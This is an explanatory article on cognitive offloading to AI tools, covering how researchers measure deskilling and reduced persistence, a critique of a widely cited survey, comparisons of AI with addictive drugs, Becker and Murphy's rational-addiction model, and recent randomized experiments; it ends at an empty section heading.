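# Cognitive offloading to AI: effects on human effort and skill, and the comparison with addictive drugs

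## What cognitive offloading is and how its effects are measured

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI system, to reduce the mental work of a task. A shopper who writes a list does not have to memorize what to buy, and a driver with satellite navigation can reach an unfamiliar address without studying a map. In their review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define it as physical action that changes the "information processing requirements" of a task to make it less mentally demanding, a definition that later researchers often cite. Their definition includes acts as small as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

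How readily people offload depends on how hard the task would be without help and on what they believe about their own abilities. According to the review's main points, as reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, those beliefs can be wrong, so people may use a tool they do not need or fail to use one they do.

People have worried about cognitive offloading at least since Socrates, who thought that writing would weaken memory (Frankel, 2025, *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, New Scientist). Today the worry is about AI systems such as ChatGPT, which some critics even compare with addictive drugs.

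People can hand over a wider range of work to AI systems than to older tools. In the TIME article *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, Pillay (2026) contrasts notebooks, calculators and maps, each of which takes over one kind of mental work, with AI systems, which people also use to analyse information, come up with ideas and make decisions. Many students now delegate the interpretation, judgement and composition that people used to do themselves. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Anthropic of 574,740 student conversations with its assistant. Creating accounted for 39.8 percent and analysing for 30.2 percent, far more than the simpler kinds of mental work on the same scale.

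Current AI assistants also rarely refuse to help, except for safety reasons. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, contrast their immediate, complete answers with the approach of a good teacher, who at some point stops giving answers and tells the student to try alone.

AI systems also make kinds of mistakes that a calculator does not. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that users therefore need enough expertise to tell a right answer from a wrong one. People who accept wrong answers are over-relying on the tool, meaning they trust it more than its accuracy justifies. Steven Shaw of the University of Pennsylvania, who co-wrote the paper that coined "cognitive surrender", uses the term for the point at which a person stops scrutinizing the output and simply follows it.

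### Five separate effects

The claim that AI weakens its users can mean several things. Suppose an accountant begins to prepare her monthly report with an AI system. The report now takes an hour instead of a day and contains fewer errors, so she gets better results with the tool. When the service is down one month, she prepares the report by hand and makes more errors than a colleague who never used AI, so her unaided performance is worse. When a formula fails, she gives up after one attempt while the colleague tries five times, which is weaker persistence. She never learned to use the software her firm introduced that year because the AI system always operated it for her, which is failure to acquire a skill. She also can no longer reconcile two sets of accounts, which she did without help a year ago, and only this loss of a skill she once had is deskilling.

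Medical writers call failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing that term alongside "deskilling" and "mis-skilling", which means learning something false from an AI system's errors.

A person can suffer one of these losses without the others. The accountant's tendency to give up would spoil her report even if she remembered everything she knew about accounts. The psychologist Lauren Richmond told Frankel that a shopper who writes a list and leaves it at home is worse off than one who had planned to remember the items. The shopper with the forgotten list is at a disadvantage in the shop, even though their memory is as good as it was the day before.

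Gilbert makes a similar distinction when he doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling. He told Pillay that maps reduced the incentive to memorize routes, but people can still memorize them. If he is right, a person who does badly without AI may need only a reason to try, unless they never learned the skill, in which case they need teaching.

Fan gives these quantities symbols. *Y* is the output that a person produces with the tool. *K*₀ is what the person can do unaided before a period of use, and *K*₁ is what the person can do unaided afterwards. The change in ability is then

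Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

A higher *Y* does not mathematically imply a higher Δ*K*. Educational psychologists have long distinguished performance, meaning how well someone does during practice, from learning, meaning the change that persists after a delay and in a new setting. Practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning, so a tool that makes practice easier can raise *Y* and lower Δ*K* at the same time.

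Deskilling appears as a negative Δ*K* in a person who already had the skill. Failure to acquire a skill is harder to detect because a beginner may still improve, but by less than they would have without the tool. Detecting that shortfall requires a comparison with beginners who practised unaided.

| Effect | What researchers measure | Whom they compare |
|---|---|---|
| Better results with the tool | Quality or speed while the tool is available | People who do the same task without it |
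| Worse results without the tool | Score after the tool is gone | People who never had it |
| Weaker persistence | Problems skipped, or time spent before giving up | People who never had it |
| Failure to acquire a skill | Beginners' gain in unaided score, ideally after a delay | Beginners who practised without the tool |
| Deskilling | Fall in the unaided score of people who had the skill | The same people earlier, and similar people who kept practising |

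### Experiments that give help and then remove it

The most direct way to measure unaided performance is to give people help, take it away and test them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes this as a common approach in recent research, with experimenters observing people before, during and after their access to AI.

Liu and colleagues ran one such experiment with 667 Americans recruited online, whom they randomly assigned to an AI group or a control group. Everyone first worked on three easy fraction problems alone. During the next 11 problems, only the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had already been given each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three test problems. Participants could press a "skip" button at any time. Wrong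 answers carried no penalty, so someone who skipped was choosing not to try, and the researchers measured persistence by the share of problems skipped.

In this randomized experiment, people were assigned to conditions by chance, so the two groups should be alike on average in mathematical skill, age, patience and every other trait, including those that nobody measured. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the condition is the likely cause.

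The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or could not solve any of the easy problems, which left 585. On the test, the AI group solved 71 percent of the problems on average and the control group 77 percent. The importance of a six-point gap depends on how much individual scores vary, so researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation. The result is an effect size called Cohen's *d*. The standard deviation here was about 34 points, which makes *d* roughly −0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

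Another sample of people would have given a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true effect. The interval for the solve rate ran from −0.36 to −0.03, which is entirely below zero. An effect of exactly zero therefore fits the data poorly, but a trivially small negative effect is still compatible with them.

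The result for persistence was less clear. The AI group skipped 10 percent of the test problems and the control group 7 percent, which gives *d* = 0.10 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.26. The data are therefore compatible with either no effect on persistence or a small harmful one.

Excluding participants after random assignment can also make the groups unequal. In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Weak students could avoid exclusion by copying answers only if they had AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The remaining control group was therefore probably more able from the start, which would exaggerate the apparent harm from AI. The researchers pointed this out and added the unaided problems at the start of the later experiment to fix this.

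Experiments are also limited because researchers usually control who has AI but not how people use it. Some participants ask for the answer and others ask for a hint. If those who ask for answers later do worse, the cause may be how they used AI, or they may have been less motivated from the start. Fan found only three experiments that randomized the form of help, for example by comparing full solutions with hints, and none that randomized how much of the thinking people did themselves.

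The length of an experiment also limits what it can measure. A 15-minute session can reveal worse unaided performance and weaker persistence, but it is unlikely to reveal deskilling, because adults do not forget how to work with fractions that quickly. To find out what people have learned, researchers have to test them later. In a 2025 experiment that Fan reviews, Barcaui gave participants a surprise test after 45 days.

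### Comparisons before and after, and records of use

Deskilling takes months or years, and few institutions will withhold a useful tool from half their staff for that long, so researchers often have to compare people's unaided work before and after the tool was introduced. This method captures real jobs and habits, but staff may leave, workloads may grow and harder cases may come in over the same period, and any of these changes can also lower scores.

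Comparing students from different years can be more informative when supervised and unsupervised test scores are also compared. Fan describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kind of problem that AI can solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they had retained and rose on unsupervised ones. Students using AI when unsupervised would produce both changes, whereas a general decline in ability would not obviously raise the unsupervised scores. The pattern suggests that AI use played a part, but students from different years may still differ in their earlier schooling or in how much effort they put into a supervised test.

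Records from AI companies cover far more people. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's assistant, draws on over four million conversations. Such records include the task, the style of the conversation and the output, but not what the user could do alone before or after. They can therefore provide evidence of better results with the tool, but not of any of the four losses. Fan concludes that the large datasets do not measure unaided ability, while the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

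### Surveys, and the case of Gerlich's

The cheapest method is to survey people about themselves. Much of the public discussion of AI and thinking goes back to one such survey. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, analysed 666 replies to a questionnaire he had promoted on social media in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their AI tool use, offloading and critical thinking on six-point scales. People who offloaded more reported less critical thinking, and the main correlation reported between the two was −0.75.

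A correlation ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing a person's score on one measure doesn't help predict their score on the other with a straight line. At −1, the scores fall exactly on a straight line, and higher scores on one measure go with lower scores on the other. The square of the correlation is the share of variation the two measures have in common, so a correlation of −0.75 corresponds to 56 percent, which is unusually large for two psychological measures.

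The paper reports this correlation as −0.75 in one table and as −0.48, which corresponds to 23 percent of the variation, in another. It also reports the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as both −0.68 and −0.49, and Gerlich does not explain the difference. His regression, which predicts critical thinking from several answers at once, fits the smaller figures better. At −0.68, AI use alone would account for 46 percent of the variation in critical thinking, but the regression, which includes AI use and seven other terms, accounts for only 24 percent. Adding terms to such a model cannot make it explain less, so −0.68 cannot be right unless Gerlich scored critical thinking differently in the two analyses.

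The journal has corrected the paper once. In *Correction*, Gerlich (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The new table reports how often people engage in "deep thinking activities", but its main figures for education are the same as those in the older table for critical thinking scores, including a test statistic of about 1,401.8. Two different outcomes would almost never match so closely, so at least one of the tables probably has the wrong label or the wrong numbers.

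A bigger problem is that all eight questions on critical thinking in the paper's appendix are self-ratings, such as how often people evaluate their sources and how confident they are that they can recognize fake news. The questionnaire contains no reasoning problems, but The Decoder's *Frequent AI use linked to lower critical thinking scores, research shows* reported that participants had taken the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test with 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 open ones. The paper encourages that reading. The questions on offloading concern search engines, smartphones and digital devices in general. One asks only whether finding information has become faster, which is about technology and hardly about offloading.

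*Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, a page from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarizes the blogger N. Pookins's February 2026 critique of the study. Pookins objects to the self-ratings, the unrepresentative sample, and the overlap between questions meant to measure different things. The study's paper supports all three objections. Of the participants, 48 percent held doctorates. Nearly identical questions about cross-checking AI output against other sources appear under both AI use and critical thinking, so their answers will correlate whether or not AI affects critical thinking. Pookins also suspects that AI wrote the paper, but the objections do not depend on that.

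Self-rating is especially problematic here because people whose critical thinking has declined may also be less able to notice the decline. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-assessment tool for AI users, acknowledges this limitation in its own approach. Careful thinkers, meanwhile, may judge themselves too harshly. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises much of this literature for relying more on how people perceive their behaviour than on how they perform.

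Even perfect measures would not show whether AI use weakens critical thinking, because people who think less critically may also choose to use AI more, which would produce the same negative correlation. Age or education could also contribute. In Gerlich's data, people with more education used AI less (−0.34) and reported more critical thinking (0.34), but holding education constant would only weaken the correlation between AI use and critical thinking from −0.49 to about −0.42. Traits that the questionnaire left out, such as how much a person enjoys thinking, can't be adjusted for in this way.

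Gerlich also calculated that offloading accounted for more than half of the association between AI use and critical thinking. The calculation requires assuming that AI use comes first, offloading second and weaker thinking last, and it cannot test that order. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* reports a study that surveyed the same people three times and still could not rule out influence in the opposite direction, because it had no baseline measurement. Gerlich surveyed his participants only once. He lists self-report and possible sample bias among his study's limitations, and proposes experiments that would vary how much people use AI and measure the change in their critical thinking.

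## The comparison of AI tools with addictive drugs

Some writers call AI tools "cognitive drugs" to compare them with addictive substances, though the phrase can also refer to pills that people take in the hope of thinking better. It is unclear who first applied it to AI. Most writers who make the comparison choose a particular drug, usually one that reflects what worries them. For example, a writer worried about companies profiting from dependence might choose opium, while one worried about workers using AI to keep up might choose cocaine.

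### History of the comparison

The oldest version of the comparison is about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914), Socrates tells of the god Theuth, who offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an elixir of memory and wisdom. The Greek word for the elixir is *pharmakon*, which can mean either a remedy or a poison, according to a guide from the University of Hawaii. Thamus answers that writing will cause forgetfulness because people who learn to use it "will not practice their memory". He is describing the loss of a skill through disuse, and does not suggest that people will crave writing or be unable to give it up.

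*Your Brain on AI*, an essay on education, connects Plato's story to drugs and chatbots. It compares small doses of ketamine, which are said to bring a calm detachment on the first day, with a silent retreat, where one man reached a similar state after about four days. The essay argues that the effort of getting there trains a person to use the result well. A player who skips to the end of a video game lacks the practice to win there, and a student who gets an essay from a chatbot misses the same kind of training. The argument is about failing to acquire a skill, so it would hold even if students found AI easy to give up.

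In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, the investor Paul Graham (2010) argues that addictive things keep appearing because ordinary technological progress makes things do more of what people want. Hard liquor, cigarettes, heroin and crack are all more concentrated forms of something less addictive. He sees the process that turned opium into heroin as the same one that makes solar cells more efficient. The difference is that people are usually content to want cheap electricity, whereas a heroin user may wish he did not crave the next dose.

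Graham inferred that, as technology accelerates, more of the things people like will become things they like too much. He expected the world to become more addictive over the following 40 years than it had over the previous 40. Customs offer some protection, but by his estimate they took about a century to turn against smoking, so new addictions may arrive faster than customs can adapt. Existing products can also become addictive, as he wrote the Internet did while he was using it. *Cautions about LLMs in Human Cognitive Loops*, a forum post, describes such products as superstimuli, which are much more intense than the stimuli in the environment where humans evolved. A candy bar, for example, is denser in sugar and fat than any natural food.

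One objection to Graham is that addictiveness may become harder to engineer. People learned long ago how to turn opium into heroin, and concentrating whatever is left may take far more ingenuity. Technology could then accelerate while the world became more addictive only slowly. The objection is weaker for AI tools, because developers make an assistant more tempting to use just by making it faster or more accurate.

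Graham wrote twelve years before ChatGPT appeared, and his distinction is harder to apply to AI than to heroin. The accountant who prepares her monthly report with AI wants a finished report and is glad that she wants it. She may also want to avoid thinking about the figures, and wish that she didn't. Each use of the tool satisfies both desires, so we can't tell from the hours she spends with it which desire leads her to use it.

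*Addicted to Chatbots* (Hanna, 2023), published within a year of ChatGPT's release, compares ChatGPT with Substance D, the drug to which a fifth of the population is addicted in Philip K. Dick's novel *A Scanner Darkly* (1977). Hanna describes people who hand over their writing to gain time for more creative work. When they are logged out, they find that they can no longer think or write well. They still have deadlines to meet, so they use ChatGPT more, which impairs them further. In the novel, the company that treats the addicts also secretly makes the drug. Hanna expected OpenAI to take on both roles too, by selling software that detects chatbot use as well as providing the chatbot.

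Hanna offers little evidence that this happens. He cites a 2022 study by Xie and Pentina as good evidence that chatbots are addictive, but it was a case study of Replika, a chatbot people use for companionship. It is therefore more relevant to emotional attachment than to handing work over to AI.

Later writers paid more attention to who profits. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) draws on Amitav Ghosh's history of the opium trade to compare companies that profit from dependence on AI with the British Empire, which deliberately cultivated opium addiction in China. The essay says the comparison is not literal. *Is GenAI Digital Cocaine?* proposes a less deliberate process. Following the writer Roberto Saviano, it describes cocaine as a drug that improves performance, so a competitive economy rewards people for taking it. AI companies earn money and their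 customers produce more, and neither has to intend a long-term decline in the customers' abilities.

In *Aimphetamine*, Raitner adds the role of employers, who pay for the tools and celebrate the heaviest users on leaderboards. He asks readers to imagine a drug with the same effects, and expects that society would not let employers require it or let it spread freely through classrooms. He assumes harms that researchers have not yet established. Pressure from an employer also differs from addiction, since someone who uses AI to avoid being fired may have no trouble stopping at weekends.

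In *Hashish and the Very ai* (Front Porch Republic, 2026), Jacob Riyeff writes that AI systems, like drugs, "impact cognition directly", which comes close to calling them "cognitive drugs". He compares AI enthusiasts with drug devotees he once knew, one of whom insisted that only people who had smoked DMT could understand what was going on in the world. Riyeff accepts that reading also changes how people think, so a direct effect on thinking cannot be enough to make something a drug.

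Many people learned of the comparison from a 2025 MIT paper, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, whose title recalls an American anti-drug advertisement. *Don't Outsource Your Thinking to ChatGPT*, an essay that defends careful use of AI, describes the paper as likening chatbot use to hard drugs. In an FAQ quoted by Willison (2025), the MIT researchers ask journalists to avoid words such as "harm", "damage" and "brain rot". The essay also notes that Wikipedia and calculators once caused similar alarm and turned out to be useful, but it concedes that warnings about smartphones and social media have proved more justified.

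### The argument in five premises

Losing a skill (deskilling) and being unable to stop using AI (addiction) are different problems, and *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) treats them as separate risks. Its keyword search of papers from leading AI conferences found none on deskilling and only two on addiction. The drug comparison combines the two problems in one argument with five premises.

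1. AI gives people the reward of a finished task without the effort. Evidence for this would be that people who use AI report less effort and just as much satisfaction. The premise would be wrong if the satisfaction came mainly from doing the work, and there is some sign of that: Chalkidis and Søgaard report that people who wrote essays with AI in the MIT experiment felt little ownership of them. It also fails whenever the tool does. *Is GenAI Digital Cocaine?* opens with an AI assistant that gave one wrong answer after another, until its user read the documentation and solved the problem in 22 minutes.

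2. Unaided effort then feels worse. An experiment would support this if people who had just used AI rated an unaided task as more unpleasant than people who had not. Equal ratings would count against it. Giving up sooner is weaker evidence, because people may simply have learned that a faster method exists, and Liu and colleagues' later results on skipped problems were compatible with no effect at all.

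3. Skill declines through lack of practice. Evidence of deskilling would support this. Stable unaided scores after months of heavy use would refute it for the skill in question. If the scores fell but recovered after a few attempts, people would merely be rusty.

4. Both changes make the next use more attractive. If this is true, people should use AI more as their own skill falls, even when the tool stays the same, and less after retraining. It would be false if their use depended only on the tool's price and quality. Growth in AI use is poor evidence either way, because the tools keep improving and a better tool also attracts people who have lost no skill.

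5. People continue against their own considered wishes. The evidence would be people who decide to cut down, have a practical alternative and repeatedly fail. Users who cut down easily, or who are content with their habits after thinking about them, would count against it. Needing a tool for one's job is not enough, since no clinically recognized addiction rests on functional dependence alone, as *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) points out.

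AI use could reinforce itself even if some of these premises were false. If AI saves effort, skills fade without practice, and people with faded skills gain more from AI, then people will use it more and more, even if unaided work feels no worse than before and nobody regrets anything. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models such a loop, in which people adjust their reliance on AI to their immediate results while their skill changes with use and disuse. In the model, small differences in initial skill can lead to different long-run outcomes. Self-reinforcing use would count as addiction only if people also failed to stop when they wanted to.

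### Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) asked whether people who plan ahead and have stable preferences could still become addicted. Under their broad definition, a person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. This can be true of jogging and religion as well as heroin.

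In the model, a person's utility *u*, or well-being, at time *t* depends on three quantities:

*u*(*t*) = *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)]

Here *c* is current consumption of the addictive good, *y* is consumption of everything else, and *S* is the accumulated effect of past consumption, which Becker and Murphy call consumption capital. It changes over time according to

d*S*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) − *δS*(*t*) − *h*[*D*(*t*)]

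New consumption adds to the stock. The rate *δ* is how quickly past effects fade on their own, and *h*[*D*(*t*)] is the amount the person removes by spending *D* to get rid of them. If *δ* is 0.5 a year and a smoker stops without spending anything on treatment, about 61 percent of the stock remains after one year.

The person chooses a lifetime of consumption, within a budget, to maximize

*U*(0) = ∫₀ᵀ *e*^(−*σt*) *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)] d*t*

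where *T* is the length of life and *σ* measures impatience. A larger *σ* gives less weight to the future.

Past consumption affects the present choice in two opposing ways. It can make the next dose more valuable, an effect whose strength we can call *a*. For a harmful good, it also makes a further dose more costly in the long run, because each addition to a large stock does more damage than the same addition to a small one. Call the strength of that effect *b*. For someone with an infinite life, a *σ* equal to the interest rate and no spending on *D*, past consumption raises present consumption only if

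(*σ* + 2*δ*)*a* > *b*

Becker and Murphy call this condition adjacent complementarity, and write *a* as α_cs and *b* as −α_ss. Impatient people meet it more easily. If *δ* is 0.5, a person is potentially addicted when *a* exceeds about 0.95*b* if they are patient (*σ* = 0.05), or about 0.67*b* if they are impatient (*σ* = 0.5).

If the condition holds by a wide margin, the level of consumption that just replaces fading consumption capital is unstable. Someone slightly above it consumes more and more, while someone slightly below it gradually moves towards abstention. A temporary event can therefore "hook" a person permanently. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who starts taking heroin under the stress of fighting in Vietnam and builds up so much consumption capital that he continues after returning home. They acknowledge that most veterans ended their drug addiction after returning,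 although many did not.

People in the model plan ahead, so they should consume less of an addictive good as soon as they expect its price to rise. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy began testing this prediction on cigarettes, and later studies have generally supported it. A similar test for AI would be to check whether employees start practising their old skills when they learn that their firm will cancel its subscription next year.

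The theory barely allows for people who continue a habit against their considered wishes. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but cannot with single people who say they want to marry but cannot. They argue that both will act when they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term drawbacks. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that this framework does not explain well why many addicts are ambivalent and want more self-control. AI use can be self-reinforcing whoever is right, because this can happen among people who have no wish to stop.

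### An invented example of lock-in

The numbers in this example are invented. A translator's skill is *k*, which equals 1 when she is in full practice. A standard document takes her 30/*k* minutes alone or 22 minutes with AI. She finds checking AI output tedious, so she uses AI only if it saves her more than 10 minutes. At *k* = 1, it would save her 8 minutes, so she works alone.

She then has a busy period in which she uses AI whenever it saves more than 5 minutes, so she uses it for every document. After some months without practice, her skill has fallen to 0.8. When the busy period ends, she returns to her old rule, but the same document would now take her 37.5 minutes alone. AI saves her 15.5 minutes, so she keeps using it.

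| Skill *k* | Minutes alone | Minutes with AI | Minutes saved | Choice under the 10-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 22 | 8 | Works alone |
| 0.9375 | 32 | 22 | 10 | Works alone, but any further loss changes this |
| 0.8 | 37.5 | 22 | 15.5 | Uses AI |

The AI has not improved, and she likes it no more than she did before. In Becker and Murphy's terms, her past use raised the value of her present use by making the alternative slower. Economists call this lock-in: she keeps using a product because leaving it has become harder, which can happen without any craving. Before the busy spell, she would have chosen AI only if it took less than 20 minutes, but now she would choose it as long as it took less than 27.5 minutes.

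Her rule implies that she dislikes using AI as much as 10 extra minutes of work. Counting those 10 minutes, a document with AI takes her the equivalent of 32 minutes, whereas it used to take her 30 alone. She is 2 minutes worse off per document than before the busy spell, even though she chose the better option for each document at the time.

She could recover her skill by practising. Suppose that each document she translates alone raises her skill by 0.02, until it is back at 1. By the same calculation, the first seven documents would take her about 21 minutes longer in total than with AI. Each later document would be faster than with AI, and by the twentieth she would have saved time overall. A person who plans as far ahead as Becker and Murphy assume, and who expects hundreds more documents, would therefore practise. She would keep using AI only if she compared the options one document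 at a time or expected too few documents to make up the lost time. Becker and Murphy also consider people who ignore the future entirely, and such people are potentially addicted whenever past use makes present use more valuable.

Lost skill could also make AI less useful. A translator who is out of practice may need longer to find the AI's mistakes, as Buçinca's point about expertise implies. If the extra checking raised her time with AI from 22 minutes to 28, AI would save her only 9.5 minutes and she would go back to working alone. Lock-in is therefore most likely where people can use the output without much skill.

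Lambiotte (2026) found similar lock-in in simulated populations in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Each person works either alone, for a payoff equal to their skill on a scale from 0 to 1, or with AI, for a payoff *b* that does not depend on skill. Practice raises skill, AI use erodes it, and people tend to copy peers who earn more. In the simplest version, a population of experts adopts AI only if *b* exceeds 1, the payoff of expert work. Once everyone has lost their skill, *b* has to fall below 0.32 before independent work spreads again. If people lost no skill, both changes would happen at *b* = 1.

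Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, among people who occasionally switch their way of working at random. He raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2 for a while and then restored it. Short increases had little long-term effect, but after an increase lasting about 16 time units or more, most people kept using AI. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, 16 units is about four months. When skill fades half as fast, the increase has to last about 23 weeks. Lambiotte chose these rates for illustration, so the durations are not forecasts for any real profession.

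People become locked in more or less easily depending on how fast they forget, but the speed of relearning determines how far the payoff *b* must fall before they return to independent work. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and earns little at first, so others have no reason to follow until that person has improved. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, independent work could spread again once *b* fell to 0.49, rather than 0.32.

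## Whether AI help makes people give up sooner

The translator in the invented example became locked in because her skill faded. AI use could also reinforce itself in people who keep their skills, if quick answers made them less willing to work at hard problems. Most of the evidence for this comes from three randomized experiments that Liu and colleagues published in April 2026. They recruited 1,222 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They concluded that after 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people perform worse without it and give up more often. Their evidence is stronger for worse performance than for giving up.

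### The three experiments

Each experiment compared two groups on three test problems that everyone did unaided. One group had practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other had practised without AI. The AI group knew that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not when they would lose it.

In the first experiment, 354 participants practised on 12 fraction problems, starting with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and ending with three-step problems. The second experiment had 667 participants and added the easy unaided problems at the start. It also gave the control group its own sidebar, with worked solutions to those problems. This sidebar disappeared before the test, so both groups lost something from the screen at the same moment.

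The third experiment tested reading comprehension in 201 participants. Each problem had two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether video game tournaments are a sport, and a multiple-choice question about how one writer would respond to the other. Participants answered one question alone, practised on five more and then took the test. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

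| | First (fractions) | Second (fractions) | Third (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed, AI and control | 185 and 122 | 308 and 277 | 85 and 83 |
| Test problems solved, AI and control | 57% and 73% | 71% and 77% | 76% and 89% |
| Effect on solving, *d* (95% interval) | −0.42 (−0.66 to −0.19) | −0.19 (−0.36 to −0.03) | −0.42 (−0.73 to −0.11) |
| Test problems skipped, AI and control | 20% and 11% | 10% and 7% | 8% and 1% |
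| Effect on skipping, *d* (95% interval) | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.48) | 0.10 (−0.07 to 0.26) | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.72) |

The AI group solved fewer test problems in all three experiments, and chance would rarely produce differences this large. It also skipped more problems in all three, but chance could easily explain the difference in the second experiment, which was the largest. Liu and colleagues suggest that skipping in that experiment varied with how people used AI, which the average doesn't show.

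The reading experiment has the clearest result on skipping, but it is based on few skips. The AI group skipped about 20 of 255 test questions, compared with two or three skips in the control group, so a handful of people could account for much of the difference. When the researchers removed the two AI users with the lowest test scores, the group's skip rate fell from 8 to 6 percent, which was still higher than chance would easily explain. Combining the second and third experiments, weighted by precision, gives a small effect on skipping of about *d* = 0.17, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.32. Combining them assumes that skipping a fraction problem and skipping a reading question measure the same thing.

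Skipping also lowers the solve rate, because a skipped fraction problem counts as a wrong answer. But skipping does not explain the whole gap in solve rates, because in the second experiment the AI group solved 79 percent of the problems it attempted, compared with 83 percent for the control group.

### Other explanations for the results

The exclusions in the first experiment could account for almost all of its result. They removed a quarter of the control group but only 3 percent of the AI group, whose weaker members could copy answers. If a quarter of the AI group was equally weak, about 42 of the 185 people left in it would have been excluded had they been in the control group.

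Suppose that AI had no effect on anyone, that these 42 people could solve none of the test problems, and that everyone else in the AI group did as well as the control group. The AI group would then average 56 percent, almost exactly the 57 percent that Liu and colleagues observed. Even if the 42 could solve one problem in six, the average would be only 60 percent. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own. When the researchers fixed this flaw in the second experiment, the gap in solve rates between the groups shrank from 16 percentage points to 6.

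To address a similar concern about the second experiment, the researchers looked only at people who had solved all three easy problems at the start, which left fewer than 300 participants. AI users still solved fewer test problems (78 percent compared with 85 percent), and the difference in skipping could again have been due to chance.

A harder problem to fix is that the control group had practised more. Its members had to work out each answer, while AI users could copy it. In the fraction experiments, two of the three test problems contain the sum 2/3 + 1/4, which also appears in two of the practice problems. One test problem exactly repeats a practice problem. The control group may therefore have scored higher because it learned more during the session, not because AI users lost anything they had before.

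Liu and colleagues report that people who used AI for answers scored an average of 10 points lower on the test than on the easy problems at the start. This does not show that they lost ability, because the easy problems had one step each and two of the test problems had more. A third group that spent the practice period on something unrelated to fractions would help show whether the AI help itself did harm or people only missed some practice. AI users would do worse than this group if the help did harm, and equally well if they had only missed practice.

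The two groups also received different instructions. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and the AI group to use the assistant however they liked, including for answers. The control group might have skipped less because of these instructions alone. The instructions in the reading experiment differed in a similar way.

The fixed payment may also matter. Participants in the second and third experiments received $3.40 however many problems they solved, so skipping was the quickest way to earn it. Someone who skips a fraction problem in a study may still persist with a tax return or an exam question.

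Finally, the test came immediately after the practice. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects last for hours or days, or whether daily use makes them build up or fade.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked the 308 people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Sixty-one percent said they had mainly used it to get answers, 27 percent to get hints or clarifications, and 12 percent said they had not used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65 percent of the test problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, close to the control group, which solved 77 percent and skipped 7 percent.

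People chose whether to ask the assistant for answers or hints, and Liu and colleagues say that the comparison is not necessarily causal. It therefore doesn't establish that asking for answers is harmful and asking for hints is safe. But Liu and colleagues also point out that the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start, which suggests that they began with similar skill and motivation.

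The scores of the people who never used the assistant are a reason to doubt that reassurance. They had practised without AI, like the control group, so the two groups should have scored about the same. Instead, the 37 non-users solved 89 percent of the test problems, compared with 77 percent in the control group. Chance would produce a difference that large only about once in a hundred experiments. The non-users were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and three easy problems were not enough to reveal it. The people who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated to begin with.

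Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, randomly assigned 900 students and young workers to three groups. The first group had to adopt AI text for an essay with minimal changes. The second had to write down a position and an outline before they could use the AI system, then compare their points with its points. The third wrote without AI. Everyone then wrote another essay alone, 15 to 20 minutes later.

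Raters scored each essay's reasoning from 1 to 7 without knowing which group it came from. People who had adopted AI text scored 0.38 points lower on the second essay than the group without AI (*d* = −0.28), but people who had written an outline first did not score lower. The main analysis excluded 241 participants, including 69 in the group without AI whose essays looked AI-written, but the result was almost the same when they were included. How people use AI can therefore affect their unaided work, at least for a few minutes. The researchers describe the instruction to adopt AI text as a deliberate extreme, so ordinary use may have a smaller effect.

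The same experiment offers little evidence that people gave up. Among those who had adopted AI text, 13 percent did not complete the second essay, compared with 9 percent of those who had never used AI, and chance could explain the difference. Among those who completed it, the two groups spent about the same time on it, 11.8 minutes for the adopters and 11.5 for those who had never used AI, although a time limit of 10 to 12 minutes left little room for a difference.

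### Later experiments

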